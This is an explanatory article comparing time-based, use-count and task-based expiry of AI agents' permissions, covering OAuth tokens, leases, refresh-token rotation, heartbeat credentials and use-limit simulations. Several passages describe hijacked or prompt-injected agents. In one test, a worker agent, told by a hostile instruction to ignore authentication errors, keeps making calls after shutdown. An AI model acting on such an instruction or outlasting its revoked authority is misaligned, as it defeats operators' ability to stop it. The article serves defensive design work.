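# Should AI agent permissions expire with elapsed time or with amount of use?

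## What a permission is and what it means for it to expire

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling outside software, with little or no human input between calls. It needs permissions to do this, such as the right to edit a database, send mail or spend money. A permission can expire at a set time, such as an hour after it is granted, whether or not the agent has used it. It can also expire after a set amount of use, such as 500 edits, however long those edits take. Or it can end when the agent finishes the task that required it.

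A time limit works fairly well for a person at a keyboard, because an hour of access allows a fairly predictable amount of work. For an agent, an hour of access doesn't correspond to any particular amount of activity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction, to shift a budget towards the ads that draw more clicks, into hundreds of calls within seconds. The same agent could then sit idle all afternoon. It therefore matters whether the limit on an agent's permission measures time or activity.

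### From a task to a tool call

A language model only produces text, and a program called the client turns some of that text into actions. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to outside software, each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. The client gives the model these definitions. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the client sends it to the server that hosts the tool. The server runs the operation and returns a result, which the client adds to the model's input for the next step. Each such request is a tool call, the usual unit for counting use.

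Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent might call a search tool and find two entries for the same person, then call an editing tool twice, first to copy the newer phone number into the older entry and then to mark the other entry as a duplicate. Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) treats this as the main difference from older software. A payroll program makes the requests its programmers wrote, so an administrator can work out which rights it needs. An agent chooses the calls, their order and their arguments, may recruit other agents, and decides when the task is done.

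Whoever grants the permission therefore does so before the plan exists. They could approve each call as it comes, but South expects people who face thousands of such prompts to start approving by reflex. The practical alternative is to permit editing in general, within bounds that include a point of expiry.

### How a credential makes the call succeed

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that "the model proposes" an action and a separate system has to decide whether to allow it. That system relies on a credential, also called a token, which is data the agent presents to prove that it holds a permission. In practice, the client stores the token and attaches it to the calls, so the model never needs to see it.

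For tools on remote servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the common web standard by which a user lets one program act for them at another. The authorization server, or issuer, is a third party alongside the client and the tool's server. It grants permissions as tokens, and renews and revokes them. When a user has to approve the access, the exchange runs roughly as follows.

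1. The client sends a request with no token. The server refuses it with the status code 401, "unauthorized", and tells the client where to find out about the issuer.
2. The client opens the issuer's page in a browser, and the user approves the access.
3. The issuer sends the client an access token, and sometimes a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for a new access token.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and that the issuer made it for this server in particular, then runs the call.
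5. Once the token has expired, the server returns a 401 again, and the call fails whatever the model intended.

In a Model Context Protocol tutorial, the issuer's sample reply gives the access token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, or one hour. OAuth has a built-in field for this lifetime, but developers who want to limit the number of calls or end the permission with the task have to build that themselves. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth scope, the label for what a token allows (files.read, for instance), includes neither limit.

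Expiry doesn't help on a server that accepts calls without a token, because there is nothing to expire. Authorization is optional in MCP, and Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement in which about 41% of 7,973 live remote servers offered tools with no authentication.

### Capabilities and delegation

Computer systems have long recorded who may do what in two ways. A system can keep a list beside each resource of the users who have access and the operations each may perform, and check every caller against it. Or it can issue tickets, called capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the presenter's right to the object it names. According to the textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, the ticket contains an identifier for a single object and the operations its holder may perform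 on that object. A capability to read and edit the customer table works for anyone who holds it, but it does not work on the payroll table.

A capability grants the right to use a resource, while a name only identifies it. For example, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that keeps a shopping basket for an agent may return a basket number, which the agent quotes in later calls. The protocol's guidance is that on a server that authenticates its callers, such a number is "a name, not a capability". Knowing the number doesn't give a caller any right to the basket, so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

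Holding a capability confers the right to use it, so the holder can pass that right on by passing on the capability. This suits agents that split their work among helpers. Delegation means passing all or part of a permission from one agent to another, and a careful delegator passes on only part. For example, an agent that can edit every customer record might give its helper a capability that can only read the records for one region. Surapani and colleagues describe token formats in which the delegating agent can add further restrictions to the helper's copy, such as a time limit, a use limit or a task identifier. These restrictions only work if the server that receives the token can interpret them.

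A capability is hard to take back for the same reason that it is easy to pass on. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission by its issuer before it would have lapsed, and textbooks and papers long repeated that capability systems could not do it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) grant that only the holder can remove a capability once the holder has it. They propose that, instead of a capability for the customer table, the issuer give the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small component that relays each request to the table. When the issuer switches the forwarder off, the agent still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the table. Neither can any helper that received a copy, since none of them ever had direct access. This method revokes access, but it requires every edit to pass through a component that the issuer can switch off, and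 many deployed systems omit one for the sake of speed or simplicity.

### Why permissions expire when issuers can revoke them

If issuers always knew when to revoke, and revocation always took effect at once, expiry would be close to redundant. Neither condition holds.

Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation: the agent completes the task, the user cancels it, someone changes the model or its prompt, a credential leaks, or an attacker's text in a document hijacks the agent (prompt injection). The issuer cannot see several of these events. It cannot tell a finished task from a paused one, because neither produces calls. A stolen token works exactly as it did for its owner, unless the issuer has tied it to a key that the thief lacks. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies a message for reporting that a token is no longer needed,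 but the client has to send it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock observes that an agent's run often lasts minutes, while credentials designed for long-running services outlive it and remain in memory, logs and configuration, where an attacker can find and use them.

The result is stale authority: a permission that still works although the reason for it has gone or the issuer has withdrawn it. The second case occurs when a revocation fails to reach a server. Lodderstedt and colleagues require a revoked token to stop working immediately, but concede that in practice some servers may have received the revocation while others have not. The length of the delay depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are only references that the server looks up with the issuer on each call, so a revocation takes effect at the next lookup. Others are self-contained,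 so the server can check them without contacting the issuer. Unless the issuer has a separate way to notify the server, it will keep accepting a revoked token of this kind until the token expires. One remedy that Lodderstedt and colleagues offer is to issue short-lived tokens, which relies on expiry instead of revocation.

Delegation widens the gap. With some token formats, an agent can narrow a token and pass it to a helper without contacting the issuer, and the helper can do the same. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because a user who withdraws the first agent's access has no clear, immediate way to revoke the tokens further down the chain. South describes several forthcoming standards for broadcasting revocations in near real time, but meanwhile recommends limiting credentials to a fixed number of operations. South argues that time-based expiry suits fast agents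 badly, while a count keeps the possible damage predictable even if revocation comes late. How predictable the damage is depends on what a single operation can do, which may range from correcting a phone number to deleting a database table.

The issuer sets the expiry condition when granting a permission, and the permission lapses when that condition is met. Nobody has to notice a problem or notify every server. Expiry limits how long or how much a permission can be used after it should have ended, but until the permission lapses, a thief or a hijacked agent can do everything it allows.

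Expiry does not have to stop the work, because software or a person can renew the permission by issuing a new one when the old one lapses. A client with a refresh token can renew without involving anyone, although under the MCP rules it cannot assume it will receive one. If the issuer renews on request without checking anything, a permission that expires hourly can continue indefinitely. In Silverlock's stricter design, each renewal checks the task's original limits again, and it cannot restore a right the agent has lost during the task or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime.

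### Three limits, and why a rate limit is not one of them

A time limit, or TTL ("time to live"), ends a permission after a set amount of clock time, whether or not it is used, as a lease does. A use limit, written *n*, ends a permission after *n* uses, however long they take. This idea has roots in research on usage control. A task limit ends a permission when a task or a phase of it ends, as in task-based authorization.

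Issuers can combine expiry conditions. Silverlock's example grant allows one agent to read three tables for one task during the next ten minutes, so it expires when the task ends or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. Surapani and colleagues propose that a system track the number of calls and the state of the work as well as the token's age, since a call that is appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth.

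A rate limit caps the number of calls an agent can make in a given period, but it doesn't end the agent's permission, so the agent can carry on when the next period begins. MCP requires servers to apply rate limits to tool calls, and South lists them among the guardrails against overload and needless cost. An agent limited to ten edits a minute can still make 14,400 edits a day for as long as its permission lasts. A use limit, by contrast, doesn't slow the agent, which can use up its whole allowance as fast as the server will accept the calls.

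### The customer-records example

The agent at the company with the untidy database has permission to edit customer records, and its current task is to merge the duplicates in one region. An agent's pace, written *v*, is the number of uses it makes per unit of time. This agent's pace varies because it edits quickly when it has something to edit and makes no edits while it waits, for example for an employee to confirm that two people with the same name and street are one customer.

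| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pace when busy | *v* = 120 edits a minute |
| Pace when idle | *v* = 0 |
| Edits needed for the merge | about 400 |
| Option 1: time limit | 60 minutes |
| Option 2: use limit | *n* = 500 edits |
| Option 3: task limit | the end of the merge |

The figure of 400 is an estimate, because nobody knows how many duplicates there are until the agent searches for them, and the use limit is set somewhat higher. The time limit needs only a clock and the use limit only a counter, but the task limit needs a person or a program to declare that the merge is over.

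## Expiry by the clock

A time limit is easier to enforce than a use limit or a task limit. To let the agent edit customer records, the issuer writes an end time into the token and signs the token with a private key. On each call, the database server uses the matching public key to check the signature, which shows that nobody has altered the end time. The server then compares the end time with its own clock and refuses the call if that time has passed.

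A server can enforce a time limit without contacting the issuer or keeping a record of earlier calls, so a company that runs its database on ten servers can let any of them answer any call. With a use limit, the ten servers would have to keep a shared running total. If the issuer goes offline at noon, a token that expires at 12:30 still works on all ten servers until 12:30, and then all ten refuse it.

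Outside programs that work on code stored at GitHub use installation tokens. In April 2026, GitHub began replacing its 40-character tokens with signed, self-contained ("stateless") ones of about 520 characters, which contain details such as the program the token belongs to. It gave performance and reliability as its reasons (GitHub, 2026).

### Leases and the choice of a term

The trade-off between short and long time limits goes back to work on shared files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In the paper, the property is a file on a central server. A workstation that keeps its own copy of the file can read it quickly, but the copy goes out of date when someone else changes the original.

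File systems of the time mostly handled this in one of two ways. Some had workstations check with the server before using a copy, which was safe but slow. Others let workstations use a copy until the server notified them of a change, which was fast but failed if the notice was lost. The Andrew file system switched from checking to notifying, and a workstation that missed a notice could then use old data for up to ten minutes, until its next check. Similarly, if the revocation of an agent's permission never reaches the server, the server may keep accepting the old permission.

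A lease prevents the server from changing a file for a set time, say ten seconds, without the holder's approval. If the holder has crashed or the network is down, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. A shorter lease reduces that wait but requires more messages.

Gray and Cheriton calculated how the length of a lease affects the number of messages. They measured *R* = 0.864 reads a second from a workstation. Without a lease, each read needs an exchange with the server. With a lease of *t* seconds, one exchange covers the read that prompts it and about *R* × *t* more, so traffic falls to 1/(1 + *Rt*) of its level without a lease. For ten seconds that is 1/9.64, or about 10%. A 30-second lease would reduce it to about 4%, but a crashed workstation could then delay everyone else's changes for three times as long. Gray and Cheriton concluded that ten seconds was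 a good choice because it put the server's total load within 5% of the load with a lease that never expires.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few seconds of the term, and it comes sooner for a busier holder. Gray and Cheriton expected faster processors to fit more operations into each term. Similarly, an agent that makes two calls a second needs to renew a one-minute token only about once every 120 calls, though renewal has drawbacks beyond the extra message. Long terms are dangerous with such a fast agent because it does more in each minute that a permission remains valid after it is no longer needed.

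### Clock error

Clocks on different machines never agree exactly. The holder of a lease reads its own copy of the file and uses its own clock to check whether the lease is still running. If the holder's clock is slow or the server's is fast, the holder may keep using its copy after the server has changed the file. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic.

The server checks a token's expiry against its own clock on every call, so the agent can't extend its access by setting its own clock back. If the server's clock is ε behind the issuer's, a token issued for a time *T* works for *T* + ε. If the server's clock is ahead, the token expires early, which is safe but may interrupt the agent's work.

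Some issuers add an allowance for differences between clocks. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* describes a five-minute extension to the configured lifetime of tokens in SAML, an older sign-in format. Five minutes hardly matters on a one-hour token, but it would make a one-minute token last six times as long as intended. Very short time limits therefore require accurate clocks.

### How many uses fit inside a time limit

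Suppose the issuer grants a permission with time limit *T* and revokes it after a time *r*, but the server never learns of the revocation. The token works for a further *T* − *r*. If the agent's pace never exceeds *v*, then

uses after revocation ≤ *v* × (*T* − *r*) ≤ *v* × *T*.

The worst case is a revocation immediately after the grant. For the agent merging customer records, *v* is 120 edits a minute and *T* is 60 minutes, so the agent can make up to 120 × 60 = 7,200 edits after the revocation, eighteen times the 400 or so that the merge requires. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the hour, the agent can make 3,600 further edits on average. A server clock that is five minutes slow raises the worst case to 7,800.

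The token fixes only the one-hour lifetime, so *v* and the bound both go up if the company moves the agent to a faster model or the agent shares its token with four helpers. A rate limit of ten edits a minute can lower the bound to 600 edits, but the merge then takes at least 40 minutes instead of just over three.

### Lifetimes in current use

One hour is a common lifetime for an access token. Okta's *What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens* lists a fixed 60 minutes for access tokens from the company's built-in authorization server. GitHub's installation tokens also last one hour. Microsoft assigns each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes by default, and lets customers choose anything from ten minutes to a day. According to Microsoft, a longer lifetime means fewer requests for new tokens, but it also lets a client keep access for longer after the user's account has been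 disabled.

Other lifetimes are much longer. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, a program that acts for a particular user can have an access token that lasts eight hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, issues temporary credentials that last at least 15 minutes and, for some types, up to 36 hours. A program can also take on a role, a named set of permissions, for a session that lasts one hour by default. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, an administrator can set the maximum from one to twelve hours. If a program uses one role's credentials to take on another, AWS caps the new credentials at one hour.

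None of these limits depends on how much the holder does. The last column below gives *v* × *T* for an agent that makes 120 edits a minute throughout.

| Credential | Lifetime | Edits possible |
|---|---|---|
| Okta access token, built-in server | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| GitHub installation token | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| Microsoft access token, default | 60–90 minutes | up to 10,800 |
| GitHub user access token | 8 hours | 57,600 |
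| AWS role session, longest setting | 12 hours | 86,400 |
| Microsoft access token with continuous evaluation | up to 28 hours | 201,600 |
| AWS session credentials for one user, longest | 36 hours | 259,200 |

Microsoft issues its 28-hour token only when the client and the server both support continuous access evaluation, which revokes access in near real time after events such as a password change or the closing of an account. The long lifetime therefore matters only when the system fails to detect an event that should end access. It could easily fail to detect that an agent has finished its task, because finishing a task doesn't change the user's account.

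Protocols made for agents also use time-based expiry. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes how A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, uses OAuth and short-lived signed tokens.

### Refresh tokens and rotation

A client with a refresh token can exchange it for a new access token every hour without asking the user again. The issuer can refuse the exchange, so a revocation that never reaches the database server still takes effect at the next renewal. The bound of *v* × *T* depends on that refusal. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standard, requires issuers in its 2025 security guidance to assess the risk before deciding whether to give a client a refresh token. It also notes that refresh tokens let issuers keep access tokens short-lived, so a leaked access token does less harm.

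The refresh token lasts much longer: 90 days at Okta and six months for GitHub's user tokens. Microsoft's expires after 90 days without use but has no maximum age, so a client that keeps using it can renew its access until someone revokes the token. A thief who copies a refresh token therefore gets far more than one hour of access.

The IETF's main remedies are to tie the refresh token cryptographically to one client or to rotate it. The issuer must do one or the other for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as phone apps. Under rotation, each exchange returns a new refresh token with the access token, and the old refresh token stops working. GitHub (2020) also issues a new refresh token at each exchange.

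Rotation can reveal the theft of a refresh token. If a thief copies the agent's token and exchanges it before the agent's client does, the issuer cancels the copied token and gives the thief a new one. When the client later presents the cancelled token, the reuse shows that two parties have held it. The issuer cannot determine which one is the thief, so it revokes the new token too, and the client has to ask the user for approval again.

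The method detects a theft only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. An agent that has finished its task has no reason to renew, so a thief who copies its last refresh token can keep renewing undetected. A limit on inactivity doesn't help, because the thief is active.

### Does scheduled replacement help?

The longest experience with forced expiry comes from passwords. Organisations made users change them every few months so that anyone who had stolen one would lose access. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether this worked, using the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university.

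They suspected that people create a new password by making small edits to the old one, such as replacing a 1 with a 2 or doubling an exclamation mark. They built a program that learned from one group of accounts which edits to try first, then ran it on the others. When the program could test unlimited guesses, it used an old password to find a later one in 41% of accounts, with an expected time of under three seconds per account. When it had to guess at a login page, it succeeded in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had made such edits before, the unlimited attack succeeded in 63% of accounts.

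Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, calculated the benefit of changing passwords at fixed intervals and found it "relatively minor at best". The US standards agency, NIST, now forbids services to require periodic password changes. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. NIST still calls for time limits on login sessions. At its middle level of security, it recommends that users log in again after at most 24 hours, or after one hour without activity.

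The 41% figure has no equivalent for agents, because software generates tokens at random and a thief can't work out the next token from the last one. The objection about timing does apply to agents. Zhang and colleagues quote a 2006 blog post in defence of password expiry, whose author concedes that expiry is useless against an attacker who intends to do all the damage at once.

Scheduled replacement is most useful against credentials that an attacker finds late, for instance in an old log file. It does little against a program that watches for leaked keys and tries them immediately. Suppose the issuer replaces a token every 60 minutes, the token leaks at a random moment, and a thief needs five minutes to complete the attack. If the thief starts at once, the attack fails only when the leak falls in the last five minutes of the token's life, so it succeeds eleven times out of twelve. If the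 thief first takes 40 minutes to notice the token, the chance of success drops to one in four, and if noticing it takes an hour, the chance is zero.

### Heartbeats: a time limit of seconds

If an hour is too long, the limit can be shortened. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) shortens it to seconds for agents that work under other agents. In the paper's motivating example, a parent agent sends out 50 helpers with one-hour tokens to repair a company's code, and begins to introduce security flaws. The operator shuts the parent down, but the helpers keep changing the code until their tokens expire. In Deochake's design, a helper's credential works only with recent evidence that its parent is still running.

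1. The parent creates a key for the helper and issues it a credential that is mathematically tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, that contains the number of the current ten-second interval, and distributes it to its helpers.
3. When the helper makes a call, the server sends it a random number. The helper signs this number together with the latest heartbeat, using its own key, and returns the result.
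4. The server checks by its own clock that the heartbeat is at most three intervals old. It also checks both signatures, and that the credential belongs to this parent.
5. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop. The last one soon becomes too old, and the server refuses every helper.

The server needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to check a permission, so the check works even when the server can't reach the issuer. The permission expires even if no stop message reaches the helpers.

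Under step 4, a heartbeat signed at the start of interval 100 remains acceptable until the end of interval 103, so the worst case is four intervals, or 40 seconds. Clock error adds to this window, which grew to 70 seconds when Deochake set the server's clock 30 seconds slow. A one-hour token allows up to 3,600 seconds, 90 times the normal window. At 120 edits a minute, the agent in the customer-records example could make 80 edits in 40 seconds and 7,200 in an hour.

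### Tests with real agents

Deochake tested the design in a closed software-engineering environment on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the frontier. In one test, five workers were making tool calls continuously when their parent was shut down. With one-hour tokens, they made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded. The tokens had nearly an hour left, and at that pace the workers would have made about 14,100 calls before expiry. With heartbeats set to cut them off within 20 seconds at worst, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

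In another test, a hostile instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only a guardrail (a filter on what the agent reads and writes), the worker made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the server refused all ten of the worker's attempts to continue. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, every agent below the root lost access within 16 seconds of the root's shutdown.

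Deochake also simulated the theft of a helper's key and its latest heartbeat. The thief could act as the helper while the parent was running, and lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. A one-hour token could have served the thief for up to 3,600 seconds, about 273 times as long. (Deochake's own figure of 295 doesn't match these times.)

These tests are good evidence that the check works as designed, and it added only 0.71% to the running time of the agents' tasks. They are less informative about large deployments, because Deochake ran them in a sandbox and has not yet tested heartbeat delivery across data centres in different regions.

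A helper has to stop when it receives no fresh heartbeats, whereas a one-hour token keeps working through an outage at the issuer. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, servers wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts. But if delivery fails completely for 40 seconds, all the legitimate helpers stop. An operator can allow a longer grace period, but a helper that ought to stop can then keep running for that much longer.

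### What heartbeats cannot stop

Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. Stopping them requires telling every server to reject the key, which is the kind of revocation that heartbeats were meant to make unnecessary. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware that the agent's software cannot read, and treats physical attacks on that hardware as out of scope.

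Heartbeats also can't show that anything is wrong. A hijacked parent keeps sending them regularly until someone notices and shuts it down. The total exposure is the time to detection plus the 40-second window. If the company takes ten minutes to notice that its agent is corrupting customer records, the agent can make 1,200 edits before the shutdown and 80 after it. Shortening the window further would barely change that total.

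The design's method for removing a single helper also has a weakness. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that helper while its siblings continue. But all of a parent's helpers receive the same heartbeat, so an excluded helper that obtains a copy from a sibling can combine it with its own key and pass every check. The method therefore depends on siblings not sharing their heartbeats.

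### Too long for a fast agent, too short for a slow task

If no questions come up, the agent finishes its 400 edits in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Its one-hour permission then has 56 minutes and 40 seconds left, enough for 6,800 more edits. An attacker who hijacks the agent at the start can make 400 harmful edits before most people would have looked at an alert, and there may be little left to protect by the time the permission expires.

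Slow tasks have the reverse problem, since a token can expire before they finish. In a forum thread, *Github token lifetime?*, a developer describes a software build that ran for about 75 minutes and then failed with a 401 error at its last step. GitHub allowed such jobs to run for up to six hours, but the token lasted only one hour. The build succeeded when the developer removed some of the longer steps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) reports the same error in scripts that retrieve tens or hundreds of thousands of items.

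The agent with the customer records might have to wait for an employee to confirm that two entries belong to one person. If the answer arrives after 90 minutes, the permission has lapsed. The agent may already have copied the newer phone number into one entry but not marked the other as a duplicate, and the entries stay half-merged until someone renews the permission.

Software can renew a time-limited permission automatically, as GitHub's programming kit does for installation tokens. Otherwise the issuer has to choose a time limit that covers the waiting as well as the work. If the merge might take three hours including pauses, the limit must be at least three hours, which is long enough for the agent to make 21,600 edits. That is 54 times as many as the task needs, and the surplus exists only because the employee might be slow to reply.

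## Expiry after a number of uses

If the permission expires after 500 edits, the agent merging customer records can wait 90 minutes for an employee's answer without using any of it up, because only edits count toward the limit. The issuer no longer has to allow for slow replies, so it can set the limit close to the number of edits the job needs.

Enforcing a limit on uses requires a record of earlier uses. In the simplest arrangement, the database server stores the number of remaining uses with the permission's identifier. When the agent requests an edit, the server checks that at least one use remains, subtracts one and runs the edit. If the limit is 500 edits, the 501st fails whether the agent attempts it after five minutes or five months.

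The issuer also has to estimate the work in advance, and a low estimate stops a legitimate task. Each pair of duplicates takes two edits. If the agent finds 300 pairs instead of the expected 200, it runs out of edits with 50 pairs still to merge.

### From CD burning to tool calls

Traditional access control theory presumed that a right allows repeated access, however often it is used, until someone explicitly revokes it, as Park and Sandhu explain in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They proposed a broader framework called usage control, in which the system can keep checking during a use, and each use can change the data that determines the next decision. This makes it easy to write rules such as "print twice" or "five times per day". The term has since spread to software that controls what people do with data after they receive it, often to protect copyright or privacy, as Akaichi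 and Kirrane describe in *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022).

One early worked example comes from copyright. Apple's iTunes at first let a customer burn the same playlist to CD up to ten times. *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* (Park, Zhang and Sandhu, 2004) expresses this rule as a number stored with the playlist, which the system reduces by one before each burn.

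Counting uses gets harder when several systems accept the same credential. A digital credential is easy to copy, so someone with permission to open one door once could keep presenting copies of the credential. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007) solved this in *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* by having each credential name a ratifier, a server that counts the credential's uses and must approve each one. They built a prototype for a system that opened office doors by smartphone.

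1. The phone asks to open a door. The door's computer replies with a statement that the phone must prove, which includes a number that identifies this request.
2. The phone assembles a formal proof from its owner's credentials, sometimes with help from other phones.
3. The phone sends the finished proof to the ratifier. If the credential has uses left, the ratifier records one and signs an approval that is valid only for this proof.
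4. The phone sends the proof and the approval to the door, which checks both and opens.

Bowers and colleagues considered counting a use at two other moments. If the count went down when the door checked the proof, nobody could tell from the proof alone whether it was valid, because the answer would depend on when they checked. If it went down whenever the phone tried a credential in step 2, the phone would waste most of its credentials on unsuccessful attempts. Counting in step 3 avoids both problems. It also provides what they call Bounded Use, which means that the number of uses across the whole system never exceeds the number allowed.

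A ratifier that has to approve every use can also refuse a credential that the issuer has revoked, if it has received notice of the revocation. A use limit is therefore most useful when the counter still works but that notice doesn't reach the ratifier. South had this situation in mind in the 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which proposed that "credentials can be constrained by execution counts" and that an agent receive "a strictly limited number of operations". The passage doesn't specify a token format or who should keep the count.

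*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a gateway between an agent and its tools. Each approved request receives a signed token with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls, and the gateway checks both before it forwards a call. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money expires after one use or 30 seconds, whichever comes first.

### Permissions as cached copies

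In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity company Okta, develops South's proposal into a theorem. The paper begins with an analogy to computer processors. Each core keeps its own copies of data from the main memory in a cache, because reading a nearby copy is faster. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches are out of date, and the hardware has to stop the other cores from using them. Gray and Cheriton's leases dealt with the same problem for files.

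On this view, a token is a cached copy of a decision that the issuer made earlier. Revocation changes the original, and the agent continues to work from its old copy. Parakhin compares four ways to limit the damage:

- **Immediate broadcast:** the issuer notifies every holder as soon as it revokes the permission. The agent can keep acting until the message arrives.
- **Periodic checks:** the agent asks the issuer at intervals whether its permission is still valid.
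- **Time limit:** the permission lapses after a set time, so the number of operations after a revocation is at most pace times time limit.
- **Use limit:** the agent has to obtain a fresh permission after every *n* operations.

The use limit corresponds to a technique in graphics processors called release consistency. A core fetches fresh data at one synchronisation point, works on its own copy, and publishes its changes at the next. Parakhin treats each block of *n* operations as the work between two such points.

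Parakhin's analogy with caches helps to organise the options, but the bound on unauthorized operations comes from a separate argument that doesn't depend on caches. Parakhin matches the four states of MESI, a standard protocol for keeping caches consistent, to four states of a permission. An invalid cache entry, for example, corresponds to a revoked permission. But MESI never invalidates a copy because a core has read it too often, and Parakhin acknowledges that expiry after a number of uses has no hardware equivalent.

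### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the agent has made *k* of its *n* uses when the issuer revokes the permission, and the news never reaches the server. The agent can still make the remaining *n* − *k* uses. After that it has to ask the issuer for a fresh permission, and the issuer refuses. Therefore

uses after revocation ≤ *n* − *k* ≤ *n*.

This argument does not depend on the agent's pace, *v*. A faster agent only reaches the refusal sooner. In the customer-records example, a limit of 500 edits allows at most 500 edits after a revocation, while a one-hour time limit allows up to 7,200. If the company replaces the model with one that works ten times as fast, the time limit allows up to 72,000 edits, and the use limit still allows 500.

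The bound also holds while the issuer is offline, since an agent that cannot renew can only finish the uses it has left. But the theorem holds only if the issuer checks for a revocation at each renewal, because otherwise the count starts again. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions of 500 uses each could make 5,000 unauthorized calls. The count must also be kept by something trustworthy. In Parakhin's simulation, each agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero. A hijacked agent could ignore its own count, so a real system would need to keep it at the server or at a gateway like the one in AGENTCAP.

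### The simulation

Parakhin compared the four methods in a computer simulation that used no AI models. In each step of the simulation, called a tick, the simulated agents perform operations, and the program counts every operation after the revocation as unauthorized. Parakhin ran each combination of method and scenario ten times.

In the fast scenario, a sales program updates customer data at a constant 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its permission at the start. In the banking scenario, an attacker takes over a payment agent that has passed its permission down a three-level delegation chain. Each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the permission is revoked at tick 100.

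| Method | Fast scenario: setting | Unauthorized operations | Banking scenario: setting | Unauthorized operations (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 ticks | 6,000 | 120 ticks | 29.9 |
| Periodic checks | every 23 ticks | 2,400 | every 40 ticks | 35.3 |
| Immediate broadcast | 5-tick delay | 500 | 10-tick delay | 14.9 |
| Use limit | *n* = 50 | 50 | *n* = 60 | 32.3 |

In the fast scenario, the agent's pace never varies, so all ten runs give the same result, which is essentially multiplication: 100 × 60 for the time limit and 100 × 5 for the broadcast. Parakhin presents the exact match between formula and result as confirmation of the theory, but it confirms only that the program works as intended, since a program that stops an agent after 50 operations will report 50 if it works. One of the matches is also doubtful. Parakhin's formula for periodic checks adds the network delay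 to the interval between checks. With the scenario's delay of five ticks, the formula gives 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800, but the prediction of 2,400 uses a delay of one tick.

The banking scenario is more informative, because there the use limit did no better than the time limit. The settings made the two limits equivalent for an agent that acts in half of all ticks, since it makes 60 operations in 120 ticks. A typical agent had made about 50 operations by the revocation, which left it ten uses under the use limit, or 20 ticks under the time limit, enough for ten uses at its pace. Three agents in the chain would make about 30 unauthorized operations either way, close to both results.

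The use limit was also less predictable. Its results had a standard deviation of 13.0 operations, compared with 2.6 for the time limit, because the agents had used different amounts of their allowances when the revocation came.

Immediate broadcast did best in the banking scenario because its messages took ten ticks to arrive, half the time that the time-limited permissions had left. But it depends on the messages arriving. Parakhin notes that a single offline agent can make the process hang or leave access open, and expiry is meant to cover such cases.

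### How much of the gain comes from the settings

Parakhin's main result is that the use limit reduced unauthorized operations 120-fold in the fast scenario. This ratio is the pace times the time limit, divided by *n*:

*v* × *T* / *n* = 100 × 60 / 50 = 120.

The ratio depends on the settings chosen. With *n* = 500 the gain would be 12-fold, and with *n* = 6,000 there would be none. A time limit of half a tick would match the use limit, since 100 × 0.5 = 50.

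Half a tick may not be a practical time limit, though. If a tick is one second, as in Parakhin's opening example, the permission would have to expire every half-second. Even Deochake's heartbeats come only every ten seconds, and a clock error of one second would exceed the limit. A use limit of 50 doesn't depend on clocks. The agent would have to renew twice a second under either limit, so the use limit saves no messages at this pace. But with a use limit, the issuer doesn't need to know the pace in advance or change the setting when the pace changes.

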